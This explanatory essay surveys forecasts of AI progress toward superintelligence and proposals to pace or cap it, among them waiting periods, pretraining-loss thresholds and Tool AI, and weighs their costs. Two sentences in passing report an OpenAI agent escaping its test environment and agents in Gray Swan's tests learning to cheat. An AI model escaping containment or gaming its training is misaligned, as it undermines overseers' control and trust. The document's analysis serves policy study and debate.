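Outsiders can easily mistake a better model for a faster rate of progress. When Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, the company's internal measure of ability rose in three months by about as much as it normally would in six. Over the next two months, improvement returned to its earlier pace, even though staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin suspects that the jump came from training a much larger model. He was speaking in July, so this doesn't contradict what Amodei wrote about the months that followed.

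### Forecasts and revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year of the first step. Some of its authors expected slower progress. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder, for example, was 2030.

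At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its forecasts to later dates. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the forecasts earlier again, moving Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

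The group's latest forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), came out in August and brought the dates slightly closer. One of its methods is simple enough to reproduce. It starts with the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a constant rate until the speed-up reaches 20. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August and a doubling time of five months. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other starting points give very different dates:

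| Speed-up assumed for August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 3.5 months | Mid-2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | Mid-2028 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's range) | 5 months | Mid-2029 |
| 1.04 (bottom of METR's range) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Raising the speed-up from 4% to fourfold therefore moves the date by only about three years, if growth stays exponential. If growth falls below that trend, all four dates are too early.

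The next milestone is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for it was less than two and a half years away, so he expected it within about a year of the automated coder. His colleague Brendan Halstead gives a one-in-four chance that unknown obstacles would stretch this interval to at least six months, whatever the model's estimate. He also thinks intervals of more than five years would become quite unlikely once AI helped design and build chips. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

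In August the AI Futures Project judged that AI was advancing at about 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario, *AI 2027*. The section on early 2026, which describes the automation of coding, holds up well, but the account of mid-2026, in which China merges its AI companies' projects, does not. AI has also attracted less public attention than *AI 2027* predicted. The January headlines about a delay now look premature, but it is also too early to say that *AI 2027* was right, because the steps that matter most for this question, automated research and what follows it, haven't happened yet.

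Tom Davidson, who is a researcher at the think tank Forethought, estimated in 2023 that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. In 2025, he and Thomas Houlden estimated that after full automation of AI research, there was about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. Three extra years of progress might not be enough for superintelligence, so these estimates are compatible with an intermediate stage of several years.

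Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They and Kokotajlo could both be partly right, since an AI company could automate its own research in 2028 while most hospitals were still testing their first agents. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against rapid economic change than against rapid progress inside an AI company, because such a company has strong reasons to adopt its own models and can test most research ideas on a computer.

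The research itself could take much longer, according to Wiblin, because parts of it, such as choosing a direction for the next two years, offer little of the quick feedback that helped AI learn to code. Those parts could lag behind coding by many years. Anthropic thinks progress could stall for lack of chips, energy or a new idea, but doesn't expect it to. People could also choose to prolong the interval. Kokotajlo and his co-authors want governments to spread the transition over "maybe a decade or so", in the words of Thomas Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026).

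One to five years between automated AI research and superintelligence seems more plausible than a few weeks or several decades. A few weeks would require r to stay high and chips and training time to hardly matter. Several decades would require the recent growth in AI's share of research to stop well short of full automation, or r to be well below 1. Either is possible, and the evidence is too weak to support a narrower range.

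### Which changes would come first?

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the order of events may matter as much as their dates, because early changes affect who has power and what tools people have when later ones arrive. It describes three possible orders.

In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress in AI research. Superintelligence then arrives in a world much like today's, where governments and firms have little experience with advanced AI.

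Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this path. AI does far more of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI than in the wider economy, where productivity growth has been close to its long-run average. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this gap could widen if AI became much better at improving algorithms but not much better at most paid work. Other evidence doesn't fit, because the companies published figures on their use of AI in research and Amodei warned publicly about the acceleration. But the figures are incomplete, and Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders knowing.

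In the "turbocharged economy" scenario, agents take on larger and larger tasks across many industries, and an intelligence explosion comes only later. People would learn by trial and error to manage roughly human-level agents. They might also face mass unemployment and new weapons before superintelligence arrived, so more time would not guarantee a better-prepared society.

AI companies' sales suggest that this path is possible. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at an annual rate of 700%, according to Wiblin, and the two were on course for more than $200 billion a year by December. Even that would be less than 1% of US GDP. Agents have also done badly at running businesses. Andon Labs put a Claude-based agent in charge of a San Francisco shop that opened with $94,000 in the bank. About three months later, the shop had $64,000, mainly because sales didn't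 cover the rent. On AA-Briefcase, the test of multi-week office projects, Claude Fable 5 met every requirement of a project only about 3% of the time.

The third order is "epistemics first", where AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it acts independently on a large scale. A government might use AI to compare the likely effects of 50 policies, or to find terms that two hostile countries could both accept. If the tools were reliable, people would understand their situation much better by the time they faced superintelligence, but if they were misleading, millions of people might trust the same wrong advice. Forethought leans towards thinking that such changes could come before superintelligent agents.

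AI can already forecast, but its trustworthiness lags behind because some of the best models still often guess when they don't know an answer. There is little sign so far that AI forecasts have changed important decisions by governments or companies. A finance ministry could start using them next month without rebuilding anything, so this path could quickly overtake the other two, but only if officials had good reason to believe the forecasts.

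## Could developers choose to stop short of superintelligence?

Most forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive assume developers will build it as fast as they can. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both argued against doing so. Dario Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people.

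This was a change for OpenAI. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*.

### Slowing down, or drawing a line

Altman and Brockman propose two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is to require developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want limits even on an AI that shares its makers' aims, because something vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI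 Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where that threshold is, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a rule that blocked a model until its developer could monitor it would matter if somebody enforced it. Still, the principles allow for superintelligence, and they would keep AI in the intermediate range only if the first threshold were low and stayed in place.

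In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common limits for companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on these proposals. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and it would set capability thresholds. Developers who train a much more capable model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.

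Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved. Amodei wants to slow down but thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable.

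In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Anthony Aguirre proposes that developers stop short of superintelligence, at least for a while, and build "Tool AI" instead. Tool AI may be highly autonomous, general or capable, but not all three at once. A program that beats everyone at Go is acceptable because it is narrow, and a system that answers questions on every subject could also be acceptable if it took no action by itself. The developer of a system that does act by itself would have to state the probability that it exceeds its permitted scope and justify that figure, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. Developers would build full AGI and superintelligence only once they could guarantee that these were safe.

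A drop-in remote worker is general, autonomous and good at its job, so it would fall close to Aguirre's line, and an intermediate superintelligence would be well over it. His proposal would therefore rule out much of the intermediate range as well as superintelligence.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

A 60-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by only about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. These figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The delay is short because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

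Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a cruder estimate. If six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, and no progress happens during the waits, waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that AI by 84 days. Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, considers this delay nearly worthless.

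Amodei has a longer delay in mind. He argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to study what goes wrong. If the delay in Gould and Bostock's model grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months after every major model. The law Amodei outlines could in principle achieve that delay, because it would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, but Anthropic's experiment can't.

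A year or two might also not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

### Measuring AI by how well it predicts text

Thresholds need a measure. OpenAI suggests pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

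loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for this measure on the grounds that most of the methods developers use to build AI products draw on abilities that come from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Someone who tracks how well that process works can therefore follow AI's progress without a separate test for every skill. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

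OpenAI's figures start with GPT-3.5, which had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

OpenAI could get there soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. However, OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so the faster fall may simply reflect newer models training on more code.

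A limit on loss wouldn't weaken as training becomes more efficient, because it applies to the result of pretraining, however little computing power that took. Some existing rules instead use computing power to decide which models they cover. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If training efficiency triples each year, after three years a developer can use 10^26 operations to build a model that would once have needed 27 times as many.

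### Similar loss, very different ability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it alone as a limit, mainly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

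Kaplan's best examples are OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores below, which come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A cap set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was far more capable. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do, but not the most.

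He also warns that a cap would change what companies work on. If they couldn't improve pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. A model trained to score well can learn to cheat, as some of the agents in Gray Swan's tests did. Companies could also use the time to find better pretraining methods for when the cap rises.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. It fits a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's capability score from its loss and release date. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. That is 52% as fast,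 with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. A three-year interval between automated AI research and superintelligence would grow to at most six years, or between four and nine given the uncertainty in the estimate. The interval could be shorter, because companies would put the effort they save on pretraining into other methods.

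Ivanov isn't sure that his result applies to the leading companies, and OpenAI's history suggests that it varies a lot over time. o3 came out less than a year after GPT-4o and scored 22 points higher, while Epoch AI says the frontier usually advances by 16.6 points a year, although the two figures may come from different versions of the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A cap would have had little effect in those years, but probably a much larger one in 2026, when loss was falling quickly.

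Companies could also cheat. Ivanov gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to every word containing the letter Z, which makes its loss infinite however capable it is. Inspectors would catch that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. The losses that Anthropic and OpenAI have published aren't comparable, since each company used its own data and units. A shared limit would need a common test on text that no company had trained on.

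Kaplan proposes combining a score for finished models, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also tracks how well people oversee the company's agents and how it uses its computing power. These measures relate more directly to the dangers people worry about, but more of them depend on judgment, so companies have more to argue over when they reach a limit.

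### What would the economy give up?

Stopping at today's models would cost the economy far more than stopping just short of superintelligence, so the cost depends mainly on where developers stop.

Suppose development stopped now and firms spent the next decade learning to use what already exists. By Korinek and colleagues' estimate, AI could affect about 22% of knowledge work, or roughly 14% of all work, but people used it for only 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. If they used it for the full 14%, and it made them 35% more productive there, the rule for small changes gives a productivity gain of

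0.60 × 0.14 × 0.30 ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5%, ten times what the same rule gives for current use. (The 0.30 is the 35% gain on a logarithmic scale.) Today's models could probably add more, because the 22% is based on older ones. But the gain would still be small next to what a drop-in remote worker might add, which the weak-link models put at 18% to 125% of output.

If development stopped at an intermediate superintelligence instead, the economy would keep most of the gains that economists have modelled, since even the fastest growth scenario in Korinek and Suh's work requires only machines that match people. It would miss the discoveries that only a much greater intellect could make, and nobody knows how much those would be worth.

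Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" with Tool AI. He argues that we already have nuclear physicists, so we can improve nuclear physics by giving them better tools. This argument is most convincing for science, where a few experts with good tools can achieve a lot. It is weaker for a care home that can't find enough staff, because a tool that needs a person to direct it doesn't replace a missing carer. Even under his proposal, Aguirre expects AI to displace many workers over a period of years, and he suggests a universal basic income or a share of assets for everyone.

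Going slowly would also help workers, since wages in Korinek and Suh's simulations hold up much better when automation is gradual.

### Lives lost to delay

The best argument against waiting is that people die in the meantime. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Aguirre admits that slower cures are "a real cost" of his plan.

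About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about six million more deaths, or roughly 0.07% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The delay would therefore save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the danger is substantial and that a year of research would reduce it even slightly should accept the delay, but someone who thinks the danger is negligible or that the year would be wasted should reject it.

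The calculation leaves out future generations and disasters that kill fewer people. It also assumes that AI wouldn't help medicine during the delay, but intermediate systems could help choose drugs and run trials, which would reduce the harm from waiting. If superintelligence would raise world output by 10%, a year's delay would also cost more than $10 trillion, but the world could still get the gains in later years.

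Aguirre adds that waiting, unlike a catastrophe, can be reversed. His argument is strong if everyone waits. If only the most careful developers do, their delay may let someone less careful build superintelligence first, and the year of extra research could make the world no safer.

### Would a limit hold?

Developers who stop gain roughly as much time as their lead over the best developer who doesn't. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of China. So if Anthropic stopped alone, a competitor would probably reach the same point within months. If every US company stopped, a Chinese company might take a year. These gaps could widen, because the followers might slow down without a leader to copy. But a delay of many years would almost certainly need an agreement that included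 China, as Lifland argues.

Competition already affects how much companies will do alone. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for everyone. The company went public in November, and its investors want it to keep up with its rivals. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, and Altman and Brockman say the pause had "a real competitive cost". Both companies want shared rules so that caution doesn't put them behind. Amodei notes that some agreements between companies would face legal obstacles without government support.

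Cheaper training would make any agreement harder to enforce. If only three companies can build a dangerous model, inspectors can work inside all three. If the cost falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes $1 billion to train today would take about $12 million after four years, and thousands of organisations could afford it. Governments could respond by controlling the supply of chips, but as costs fell they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

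The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Once a company has published a model's weights, a later agreement can't recall the copies. Users can remove most of the safeguards and keep improving the model with better training methods, the kind of progress Ivanov measured at fixed loss. A lasting limit would therefore have to stop developers from releasing the weights of models close to it. Small firms and researchers would lose something valuable, and Aguirre acknowledges the tension between spreading power widely and keeping dangerous systems under control.

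Limits would also have to cover models that the public never sees. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above the best one on sale. A company could use such a model in its own research for months. Embedded evaluators could discover this, but the public might learn little from them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

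Companies would also argue about what counts as crossing the line. AI has helped developers write code and filter data for years, and Amodei wants to forbid only something much closer to AI that builds its successor alone. Anthropic's waiting period lets staff use a new model for safety work but not for capabilities research. But a better method for finding a model's mistakes could help developers make the next model safer or more capable.

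Tying the limit to human ability is even harder. Altman and Brockman want to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, but a loss of 0.70 has no fixed relation to what people can do. The same model may be far better at mathematics than any mathematician and worse at design than an ordinary designer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If governments chose a number now, they would be guessing what a model just inside the limit could do, and they could check their guess only by letting somebody build one.
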